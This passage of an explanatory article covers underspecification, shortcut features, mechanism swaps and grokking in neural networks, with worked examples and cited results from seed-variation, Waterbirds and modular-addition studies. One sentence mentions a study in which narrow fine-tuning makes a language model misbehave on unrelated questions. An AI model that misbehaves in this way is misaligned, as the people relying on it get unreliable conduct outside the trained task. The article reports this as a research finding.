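# Agreement on Training Data and Divergence Elsewhere When a Neural Network Changes Mechanism

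## How two models can agree on the training data and differ elsewhere

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights using a procedure such as gradient descent, which repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from their targets (the loss) and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Nobody specifies how the network should get from input to output. The computation that produces a given behaviour is the network's *mechanism* for that behaviour, and an identifiable set of weights and units that carries out a mechanism is a *circuit*.

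A network's weights can keep changing long after it fits its training examples, so a different mechanism may come to determine its output. This change is a *mechanism swap*, whether or not the old mechanism survives in the weights. If both mechanisms fit the training data equally well, the data cannot determine how the network behaves on new inputs. That behaviour then depends on factors such as the starting weights, the order of the examples, the optimiser's settings and the length of training, which developers mostly choose for convenience. Developers usually judge a network by its score on familiar inputs, and that score could hold steady while behaviour elsewhere changes.

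### An example with two inputs

A simple example has two numerical inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a target $y$. In the training data, both inputs always equal the target, so the input (2, 2) has target 2 and (5, 5) has target 5. The rules $y = x_1$, $y = x_2$ and $y = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ all have zero error on this data. The table also includes a fourth rule, which stores the training answers and outputs 0 for any other input.

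| Rule | (2, 2), a training example | (3, 3), new but of the same kind | (1, 0), unlike anything in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y = x_1$ | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| $y = x_2$ | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| $y = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Stored answers, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

At (1, 0), the three formulas give 1, 0 and 0.5. This makes (1, 0) a *disambiguating input*, an input on which mechanisms that agree on the training data give different outputs. The training data doesn't determine which of the three answers is correct. Someone who built the model to read $x_1$ would call 1 correct, but the examples don't show that intention.

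The algebra also shows that the starting weights completely determine the model's answers off the training data, even though they don't affect its final training error. Suppose the model computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with two trainable weights. When both inputs equal $x$, the squared error is $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 x^2$, which depends only on the sum of the weights, so every pair that adds up to 1 is a perfect solution. The gradient is the same for both weights, so each training step changes them by the same amount, and the difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its initial value. Training that starts at (0, 0) therefore ends at (0.5, 0.5), the averaging rule. Training that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3) and outputs 0.7 for the input (1, 0). In a real network, a random number generator supplies the starting weights and usually the order of the examples. The number that fixes all these random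 choices is the *seed*.

### Which inputs reveal a difference

The *training distribution* is the source of the training examples, including which inputs it typically produces and how often. In the example, it produces only pairs of equal numbers. An *in-distribution test* scores a model on examples from the same source that developers held out of training. Inputs that the source never or almost never produces are *off-distribution*.

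Ordinary testing is meant to catch rules like the stored-answers rule, which fails on the held-out pair (3, 3). If a network first memorises its examples and much later learns a general rule, a phenomenon called grokking, the change shows up as a jump in its held-out score. But a switch from $y = x_1$ to $y = x_2$ changes no answers on the training or held-out examples, however many equal pairs the developer tests. To detect it, the developer has to test an input with unequal numbers.

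The term "off-distribution" is used in different ways. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, define the out-of-distribution setting as one where test inputs come from a distribution $P_{\text{OOD}} \neq P_{\text{train}}$, and note that standard supervised learning has no formal guarantee there. By that definition, even a change in the frequencies of familiar inputs counts. A stricter sense, covering only inputs that never occur in training, matters more for hidden changes of mechanism, though in practice inputs that almost never occur are as much of a problem. If one training example in a thousand is a disambiguating input, a test of 10,000 held-out examples contains about ten of them, and two models that disagree only on those ten differ in accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

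### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, turned this into a definition. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $f$ a predictor, meaning a function from inputs to outputs. Its risk is its expected loss on a fresh example from $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right]$$

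A training pipeline (the data, the architecture, the optimiser and the rest of the recipe) is *underspecified* if it could return many predictors with similar, near-optimal risk. $\mathcal{F}^*$ denotes this set of predictors. In the two-input example, $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains every pair of weights that sums to 1. A solution that the architecture can represent but gradient descent never reaches does not count, because the pipeline could not return it. A large $\mathcal{F}^*$ is harmless if its members behave alike wherever people will use them, but if they differ on other distributions, checking only in-distribution risk cannot distinguish them.

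D'Amour and colleagues also use an epidemic model with the same structure as the two-input example, in which $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average infectious period. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine that difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ individually. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ days and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so the two forecasts start out indistinguishable. In the model, however, infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and under 5% in the second. With their own parameter sets, D'Amour and colleagues obtained peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and the resulting forecast depended on the initial value of $D$ in the fitting procedure.

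Underspecification is different from a failure in which using the wrong feature improves the score on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the lesions they thought cancerous, possibly using information that is not in the image, so a predictor with the best possible in-distribution score would have to use the ink. In the two-input example, the equivalent would be to add a little noise to $x_1$ in the training data and leave $x_2$ exact. Then $y = x_2$ is the unique best rule, and a developer who wanted the model to use $x_1$ could not fix the problem by choosing a different seed.

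The two failures can be told apart by comparing identically trained models, which should share the same defect if the data reward the wrong feature but vary in their behaviour if the pipeline is underspecified. Repair also differs, because an underspecified pipeline may already be able to produce a model with the wanted behaviour without losing ordinary accuracy, and the difficulty is getting it to produce that model.

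### Retraining with only the seed changed

D'Amour and colleagues tested this on several deep-learning systems. They trained the same pipeline many times, changing little more than the seed, and confirmed that the resulting models had nearly equal in-distribution scores. They then ran every model through *stress tests*, each using inputs designed to probe one specific requirement. They measured the spread in stress-test scores and checked whether in-distribution scores predicted it, since such a relationship would mean the models were not really equivalent to begin with. Because the method samples only a small part of $\mathcal{F}^*$, a wide spread is much more informative than a narrow one.

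For their image-classification study they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The effect was quite selective. For brightened images the standard deviation was 0.3 points, and for ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, it was 0.2. For the corrupted images, the confidence intervals on the correlation with ordinary accuracy all included zero, so picking the copy with the best ordinary score would have been no help in finding the best one on pixelated images. (Between models of different designs and sizes the two kinds of accuracy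 do tend to rise together, which is a separate finding.)

All 50 copies lost more than half of their accuracy to pixelation, and this shared loss was much larger than the differences between seeds. Even on familiar inputs, copies with equal scores gave different answers. On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images. They disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5% of ordinary images of the same object classes.

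The best-known result of this type comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They started with BERT, a 2018 language model that had already been *pretrained*, or trained at length on general text. They then *fine-tuned* 100 copies of it, which means training them further on a narrower task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using examples from the MNLI dataset. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's held-out examples.

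McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs on which surface rules fail. One such rule is to answer "it follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This often gives the right answer in MNLI, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0.0% for the worst copy to 66.2% for the best, with a mean of 19%.

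Even the best copy in that range was only modestly better than random guessing between the two answers, which gives 50%. The range therefore does not quite support the claim, sometimes made, that some copies learned grammar and others learned to match words. On another kind of pair, passives such as "the student was stopped by the doctor", no copy got above 4%. This consistent failure looks more like a bias that the models share, whether it comes from MNLI or from the BERT weights that all 100 started from. The weakness also showed up slightly in ordinary data. Some of the MNLI items that every copy got wrong had heavy word overlap and a correct answer other than "it follows", but there were too few of them to separate the copies' scores.

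Experimenters can separate rules more cleanly when they control the data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes networks trained on strings of parentheses that fit two rules equally well. One rule accepts a string if it has as many closing as opening parentheses, and the other also requires them to nest properly. The string ")(" satisfies the counting rule but breaks the nesting rule. On strings like that, a network that learned nesting scores 100% and one that learned counting scores 0%, so the score shows which rule the network learned. The intermediate HANS scores probably reflect some mixture of rules, which accuracy alone cannot separate.

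McCoy and colleagues thought the variation arose because the loss has many local minima that training is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences determine where a run ends. They also conjectured that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. MNLI accuracy stayed within one percentage point, but results on HANS and similar tests varied with both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07.

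### Seed variation in newer models

ResNet-50 and BERT are old models, so their results should not be taken as representative of current ones. The weakness that HANS tests for still appears in a much larger model. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI, correctly answered only 39.2% of the HANS items in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. That figure is an average accuracy, and measuring variation across seeds requires repeated runs.

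*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports this kind of divergence in Granite-Speech-2B, a speech-recognition system that joins an audio encoder to a language model. The researchers fine-tuned it with six seeds on 460 hours of read audiobooks. All six runs began from identical weights, so they differed only in the order of the data and in dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. On held-out audiobooks, the six word error rates lay within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings with more varied speakers and accents, they spread over 8.57 points, and the seed with the best audiobook score did worst. With an 8-billion-parameter version and three seeds, the spreads were 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

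In their follow-up runs, most of the variation in the fairness measures remained after they turned dropout off, which suggests that data order was responsible, though they could not exclude small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic. Training on a larger and more varied set of 960 hours greatly reduced the seed's influence on those measures but did not remove it. Training three times as long on the original 460 hours increased the variation somewhat and left the audiobook error rate unchanged. The effect therefore occurs in a recent system, and its size depends heavily on the data, but six seeds and one family of models are too few to support a more exact conclusion.

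Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small Transformers (the architecture behind current language models), identical except for the seed, on text about distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned every network to compute the angle between two lines drawn through four cities. In fine-tuning, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere; the off-distribution test mixed the two groups. The final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, and the median network reached 89% accuracy on new same-group problems. On mixed-group problems, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 networks reached 30%. Low pretraining loss was a weak predictor of mixed-group accuracy, since only two of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among those 15, about as many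 as expected by chance.

Yang and Park also intervened on the networks. Before fine-tuning, they trained a network that generalised poorly to imitate one that generalised well. When the poor network imitated the good one's *outputs* on the pretraining text, the two agreed more often than before, but mixed-group accuracy stayed at the floor of about 7%. When it instead imitated the good network's internal activity at one layer, and kept doing so through fine-tuning, mixed-group accuracy rose to 27 or 28%. Copying part of the internal computation therefore carried over what governed behaviour on unfamiliar problems, which closer agreement on familiar text had not done. They repeated the internal-copying result in two real language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, both tiny by current standards. They point out that pretraining real language models many times is expensive, which is largely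 why evidence of this kind is scarce for big systems.

Searches for alternatives do not always succeed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examines a case where fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a language model misbehave on unrelated questions. The researchers varied the learning schedule to look for a different local minimum with the same training loss and better general behaviour, and found no convincing example. This is weak evidence that no such minimum exists, but it is a reason to measure underspecification for each pipeline and each behaviour rather than assume it.

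### Separate runs and a single run

All of these experiments compare separate runs. They show that one pipeline can produce several different solutions, which a mechanism swap requires, but not that a single run ever switches from one solution to another. McCoy and colleagues tested each BERT once, at the end of fine-tuning, and Ginjala and colleagues used each run's final *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. Yang and Park report the highest mixed-group accuracy that each network reached during fine-tuning, which doesn't show how accuracy changed before or after the peak.

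Evidence that a network has swapped mechanisms has to come from two checkpoints of the same run that score equally in distribution but answer disambiguating inputs differently. Plain gradient descent cannot produce such a pair in the two-input example. Once $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, the error and its gradient are both zero, so the weights stay at the point where they reached that line. Something other than the training error would have to move them along the line from $y = x_1$ towards $y = x_2$.

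## Shortcut and core features inside one network

In the two-input example, the weights acted directly on the inputs. In a deep network, the final layer acts on *features*, which are properties of the input that earlier layers compute, such as the shape of a beak or the presence of water. If a network already computes two features that each fit the training data, it can change mechanism by reweighting them, without learning new features.

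Researchers have mostly studied this with one *core feature*, which the designers want the network to use, and one *shortcut feature*, often called a "spurious" feature, which predicts the label only because of how people collected the training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures arranged the same way, but fell to random guessing when location no longer matched the category. It had learned to use location, although shape would also have worked on the training pictures, as would the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

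Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on in-distribution tests and fail on out-of-distribution ones. This definition concerns only outputs, so it leaves open whether a network that classifies images by object location also computes shape internally.

### Two features and one output

Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and its final layer computes

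$$\text{logit} = a \cdot \text{core} + b \cdot \text{shortcut}$$

The logit's sign gives the answer and its size gives the confidence. "Core" is +1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if it looks like a landbird, while "shortcut" is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. In the training data, the background always matches the bird. The table compares two settings of the weights, with the probability of "waterbird", $1/(1+e^{-\text{logit}})$, in brackets.

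| Image | $a = 3, b = 1$ | $a = 1, b = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water (training) | 4 (98%) | 4 (98%) |
| Landbird on land (training) | −4 (2%) | −4 (2%) |
| Waterbird on land (conflict) | 2 (88%) | −2 (12%) |
| Landbird on water (conflict) | −2 (12%) | 2 (88%) |

As in the two-input example, the training outputs depend only on the sum of the weights, so the two settings have the same loss. They give opposite answers on the conflicting images, which are the disambiguating inputs here, because those answers depend on whether $a$ is larger than $b$. A small change from (2.1, 1.9) to (1.9, 2.1) therefore reverses every answer on the conflicting images without changing any training output.

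Real image classifiers can come fairly close to this form. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) examined a network trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto landscape photographs. They ran it on each bird against plain grey, on each landscape without a bird, and on the combined picture. The logits for the bird and the landscape added up to approximately the logit for the combined picture. A theoretical counterpart, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), analyses a simplified model of the data in which error on the hardest group of examples rises as the classifier aligns with the shortcut direction and falls as it aligns with the core direction.

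### Why training favours shortcuts

Part of the explanation lies in the data. Geirhos and colleagues point out that most photographs of cows show grass, and that training a classifier rewards any feature that separates the classes, whether or not it defines the object. They also argue that larger datasets don't remove the problem, because systematic biases persist in them. This explains why a shortcut is available, but not why a network would use it when the core feature predicts the label equally well.

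Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, attribute the choice to *simplicity bias*, a tendency of standard training to find simple solutions. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. A feature is simple if one threshold separates the classes, and more complex if the classes lie in several alternating bands.

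In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to determine the label. Each half was randomised in turn to find out which one a network used. Randomising the digits destroyed performance, but randomising the vehicles left the logits essentially unchanged, and this held for four network designs. One of these designs reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify the vehicles alone, so the vehicle half wasn't too hard to learn. Networks relied on a simple feature even when this lowered their accuracy. On synthetic data with one simple feature that was 95% predictive and several complex ones that were 100% predictive, they used only the simple feature and scored about 95%.

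Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. Their data had a simple coordinate, a three-band coordinate and noise. After a few training steps, the weights on the simple coordinate were much larger than those on the banded one, which had barely changed from their random starting values. A rough intuition is that a single threshold on the banded coordinate gets one outer band right and the other wrong, so early gradients have no consistent direction. Using the simple coordinate reduces the loss immediately, and once the network has fitted the examples this way, little error remains to drive further learning. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) reaches a similar theoretical result for a two-layer image network, in which the shortcut feature grows quickly and the core feature barely changes.

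This kind of bias would be hard to find by retraining with new seeds, because all the runs would share it. Shah and colleagues found that even ensembles of independently trained networks ignored every complex feature. It is less clear how far such extreme results carry over to natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic datasets because the field lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature.

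In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) distinguished the features a network uses from the features it represents. They measured use by testing networks on data where only one feature still predicted the label. They measured representation with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recover a feature from the activity of a frozen network. A feature that a probe can recover is *decodable*.

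In one set of experiments, the inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried a harder one that required combining digits nonlinearly. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, but networks already relied more on the easy one when it matched only 80% of the time. A probe could recover the easy feature even when that feature was useless for the task, but could reliably recover the harder one only when the network was using it.

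Hermann and Lampinen found less complete suppression in networks trained on pictures of coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape much less so. In some layers, shape was less decodable than before training. Still, unused features often remained partly decodable. Networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as the features' decodability in an untrained network. Training therefore seems to amplify whatever is easiest to decode at the start.

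### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues asked how well a network could do if only the weighting of its features changed. Waterbirds is suited to this because its images fall into four known groups. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so the background conflicts with the bird in 5% of the images. Their procedure has four steps:

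1. Train a ResNet-50, already pretrained on ImageNet, on the ordinary training images.
2. Discard its final layer and freeze everything before it. The frozen part turns each image into 2,048 numbers.
3. Fit a new final layer to these numbers, using about 500 held-out images with all four groups equally represented, so that the background no longer predicts the bird. A penalty pushes the weights on unhelpful features towards zero. Repeat this on ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.
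4. Measure test accuracy separately for each group and report the lowest, called *worst-group accuracy*.

Kirichenko and colleagues applied the procedure to several datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the shortcut is gender, because few of the blond people are men. In MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset on which McCoy and colleagues trained BERT, the shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which often accompanies contradictions. The mean in the table weights each group by its share of the training data, so it is the in-distribution score.

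| Dataset | Worst group, before → after | Mean, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, no conflicting images in step 1 | 31.9% → 89.9% | 96.0% → 94.3% |
| CelebA | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |

The second row is the most striking because that network had never seen a waterbird on land or a landbird on water while its features were being trained, yet it classified most of them correctly with only a new final layer. The balanced images for this row came from the training set. In a related experiment, a network that had seen only matching backgrounds scored 38.4% on its worst group of ordinary test images but 94% when the birds stood on plain grey.

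In the Waterbirds result, however, the two mechanisms don't fit the familiar data equally well. Retraining lowered in-distribution accuracy by 3.9 points, because the background helps classify images drawn from the training distribution. To that extent, the data favor the wrong feature, as they did with the surgical ink in the skin-lesion classifier. MNLI is closer to the logit example, since worst-group accuracy rose by 8.8 points while mean accuracy fell by only 0.7.

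Ordinary training settings can also shift the weighting. When Kirichenko and colleagues increased weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, tenfold, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 74.9% to 24.1%. After last-layer retraining, the same two networks scored 92.9% and 88.0%, so most of the drop came from how the final layer combined the features. The increase in weight decay also lowered mean accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.4%, so a developer comparing the two networks' means would have seen a much smaller difference.

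### Changes in weighting during a run

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, compared standard training with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, standard training reached 68.9% worst-group accuracy and group DRO reached 90.7%. With retrained final layers, the two models reached 91.1% and 89.9% respectively. Group DRO's original advantage apparently came mostly from weighting similar features better, not from learning better ones.

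Izmailov and colleagues also compared checkpoints from group DRO training on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 90.6% at the checkpoint with the best validation result and 66.3% at the last one. Retraining the final layers brought these to 91.1% and 90.4%, so the later network had lost almost none of the core information. They suggest that networks may start to give shortcuts more weight late in training while still encoding the core feature.

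This is close to a mechanism swap within a single run, but the checkpoints aren't matched on in-distribution accuracy, which they would have to be to demonstrate a hidden swap. The decline could also occur because a network that trains for a long time can memorise its few conflicting examples individually, and then it no longer needs a general rule for them.

Izmailov and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy when only a new final layer was trained on Waterbirds. Most of the bird features therefore came from pretraining, and later training mainly left them intact, which is another reason to be careful with Waterbirds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds from random weights, retraining its final layer raised worst-group accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%. On CelebA, which has more than 160,000 training images, the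 same procedure raised it from 39.8% to 85.0%. Shortcut and core features can therefore coexist without pretraining, at least when there is enough data.

### Decodable features that a network does not use

If a new final layer can detect a feature, the network's activity contains information about it. The original final layer may not have used that information, and training on the task may not have produced it. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a control on pictures like the stacked digits and vehicles. They trained a network on the simple digits alone, then fitted a new final layer to complete pictures whose lower half showed a coat or a dress. The network could then tell the two garments apart with 92.1% accuracy, although only its final layer had been trained on clothing. Networks trained on complete pictures in which the digit always matched the garment did about equally well, so their high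 score is not evidence that this training had taught them anything about clothes. When the digit matched in only 95% or 99% of the training pictures, networks beat the control, so they had learned something about the garments.

The same gap exists in language models. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) warns that probes can detect correlations that the network does not use, and reports that the most selective features often don't have the largest causal effect. To show that the network uses a feature, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by removing the feature from the network's activity and checking whether the output changes.

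Sometimes the network contains no core feature to recover. With vehicles in the lower half and a digit that always matched, the digits-only control reached only 61.4%, and networks trained on the complete pictures did no better. Hermann and Lampinen's hard binary feature was also missing from networks that didn't use it. In such cases, reweighting the network's features would not produce the core mechanism, because the network would have to learn it first.

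Last-layer retraining also requires somebody to know the shortcut and to have examples that break it, which may not exist. In one dataset of chest X-rays, the task is to detect a collapsed lung. Many patients with this condition already have a chest drain to treat it, so the drain works as a shortcut. Izmailov and colleagues knew of no image in the dataset of a healthy patient with a drain, so they could not build a balanced set. Retraining improved their worst-group measure only from 68.8 to 71.6, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

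Researchers can sometimes generate the missing examples. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes a benchmark for vision-language models, which process images together with text. For each error that reviewers attributed to a shortcut, an image generator produced ten pictures with the shortcut feature and ten without it. Because the method starts from known errors, it can only cover shortcuts that have already caused one.

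### Shortcuts in vision-language and language models

Some vision-language models work without a final layer trained for each task. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), the model converts an image and several candidate captions into lists of numbers, then chooses the caption whose list is most similar to the image's. The caption's numbers act as the weights $a$ and $b$. In principle, rewording a caption could therefore change how much the background counts, without any training.

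*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports an intervention on a Qwen language model that separates a shortcut's influence from the rest of the computation. The experiments test physics shortcuts by comparing a base version of each problem with a version containing a distracting cue, which lowers the model's confidence. The researchers disabled four *attention heads* (components that move information between positions in the text) in layer 16 and measured how much of the lost confidence returned, on a scale where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

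Recovery averaged 1.87 over 20 families of problems, so the model became more confident with the distractor than without it. One head accounted for nearly all of this, recovering 1.85 by itself. Random disturbances of the same size recovered only 0.02. On 40 other families, accuracy was 70.0% before the intervention and 71.3% after it, which suggests that the model did not need the heads to solve the problems.

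In this model, part of a shortcut's influence passes through a narrow route, and removing that route leaves ordinary performance roughly unchanged. The samples are small, and the main effect is on the model's confidence rather than its answers. The experiment didn't test whether training alone strengthens or weakens the route.

In the same study, intervening on these heads also worked for a second type of cue, but linear probes found nearly perpendicular directions for the two cues (cosine similarity 0.018). Someone who looked only for the first cue's direction would probably have missed the second, even though both cues acted through the same heads.

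## How a generalizing circuit replaces a memorizing one in grokking

In grokking, a network that has memorised its training examples switches late in training to a general rule. Researchers understand this change of mechanism best because, on small arithmetic tasks, they have worked out the general mechanism from the network's weights and tracked how it develops during training.

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the effect. They trained small Transformers to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, using part of each table as training data. Each number was represented by an abstract symbol that carried no information about its size or order. When they trained a network on half of the division table, its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely moved until about step 100,000 and took almost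 a million steps to approach 100%.

### Two ways to add modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which is 17 past a full turn, so the answer is 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer Transformer on a random 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest.

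A lookup table that stores the training answers gets all 3,830 training pairs right. On the other pairs it can only guess at random, which gives the right answer one time in 113. A network that adds the numbers gets every pair right. The two mechanisms therefore give identical answers on the training data, and almost every held-out pair is a disambiguating input, meaning one on which their answers differ.

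Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds by using angles, in four steps:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The first layer of weights outputs the sine and cosine of this angle, and does the same for $b$.
2. It adds the two angles using standard trigonometric identities. With $A$ for the first angle and $B$ for the second, these are $\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$ and $\sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B$.
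3. For each possible answer $c$ from 0 to 112, it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer and is smaller for every other $c$. Angles repeat after a full turn, so 130 and 17 count as the same number.
4. It adds up these cosines over several frequencies. The total is the logit of $c$, and the answer with the highest logit is the output.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. At $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn of 113. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the five cosines sum to 5 for the right answer and to about 1.4 for the one that is off by 8.

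Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the computation. When they removed the five frequencies from the activity that feeds the output layer, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73). When they instead removed everything except those frequencies from the logits, the loss fell by 70%. Four more runs with other seeds learned the same algorithm with different frequencies. (Researchers have since recovered other algorithms for modular addition from networks with different designs.)

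### The three phases of training

Once the final algorithm is known, each mechanism can be measured separately at earlier checkpoints. The *restricted loss* is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except the five key frequencies, so it falls as the trigonometric circuit improves. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. A lookup table hardly depends on any particular frequency, so the excluded loss stays low while the network relies on memorisation and rises when the network starts to use the trigonometric circuit to answer the training pairs.

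Training ran for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data), with one weight update per epoch. The main run went through three phases before it stabilized.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
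| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

The middle row shows that grokking is less sudden than it is usually described to be. The trigonometric circuit forms over about 8,000 epochs, during which the test loss does not improve. By the time test accuracy jumps, the circuit is largely complete, and the remaining change is mostly the removal of the memorised answers.

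A gradual change can produce a jump in held-out accuracy because the two circuits' logits are added together. Suppose the generalizing circuit adds 4 to the right answer's logit, and the memorizing circuit adds 6 to the logit of the answer it has stored or, on a held-out pair, of some wrong answer. On a training pair, both circuits add to the right answer, which gets 10. On a held-out pair, the network outputs the wrong answer because 6 is more than 4. If the contributions later shift to 7 and 3, the right answer on the training pair still gets 10, but the held-out output is now correct. The held-out output changes when the two contributions cross at 5, and many held-out pairs reach this point at about the same time.

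### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

A network replaces a mechanism that already answers every training example correctly partly because its loss is still above zero. The usual loss for such tasks is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. If the right answer has logit 10 and the 112 wrong ones have logit 0, the loss is about 0.005. At logit 15 it is about 0.00003. Training therefore keeps raising the right answer's logit, which usually requires larger weights.

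Weight decay pushes the other way, since it adds a penalty on the size of the weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the total as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the *parameter norm*, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the decay. They call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm. When two circuits both fit the training data, shifting weight from the less efficient one to the more efficient one lowers the total loss. On their account grokking happens when the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one and also slower to learn.

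A simulation tested this explanation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and the other correct only on the training examples. Gradient descent could change only how strongly each table contributed. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, test loss fell after a delay. When the general table was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when the two tables were equally quick to learn, test loss fell along with training loss.

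The simulation does not explain why real general circuits are slow to learn, which Varma and colleagues list as an unsolved puzzle. A lookup table improves with every answer it stores, but Nanda and colleagues suggest that the parts of a general circuit are nearly useless without each other, so the gradient strengthens each part only weakly until the others have formed.

#### The critical dataset size

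A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store something new for almost every added example and so needs a larger norm to keep its logits at the same level. A generalizing circuit already answers the new examples correctly and needs no change.

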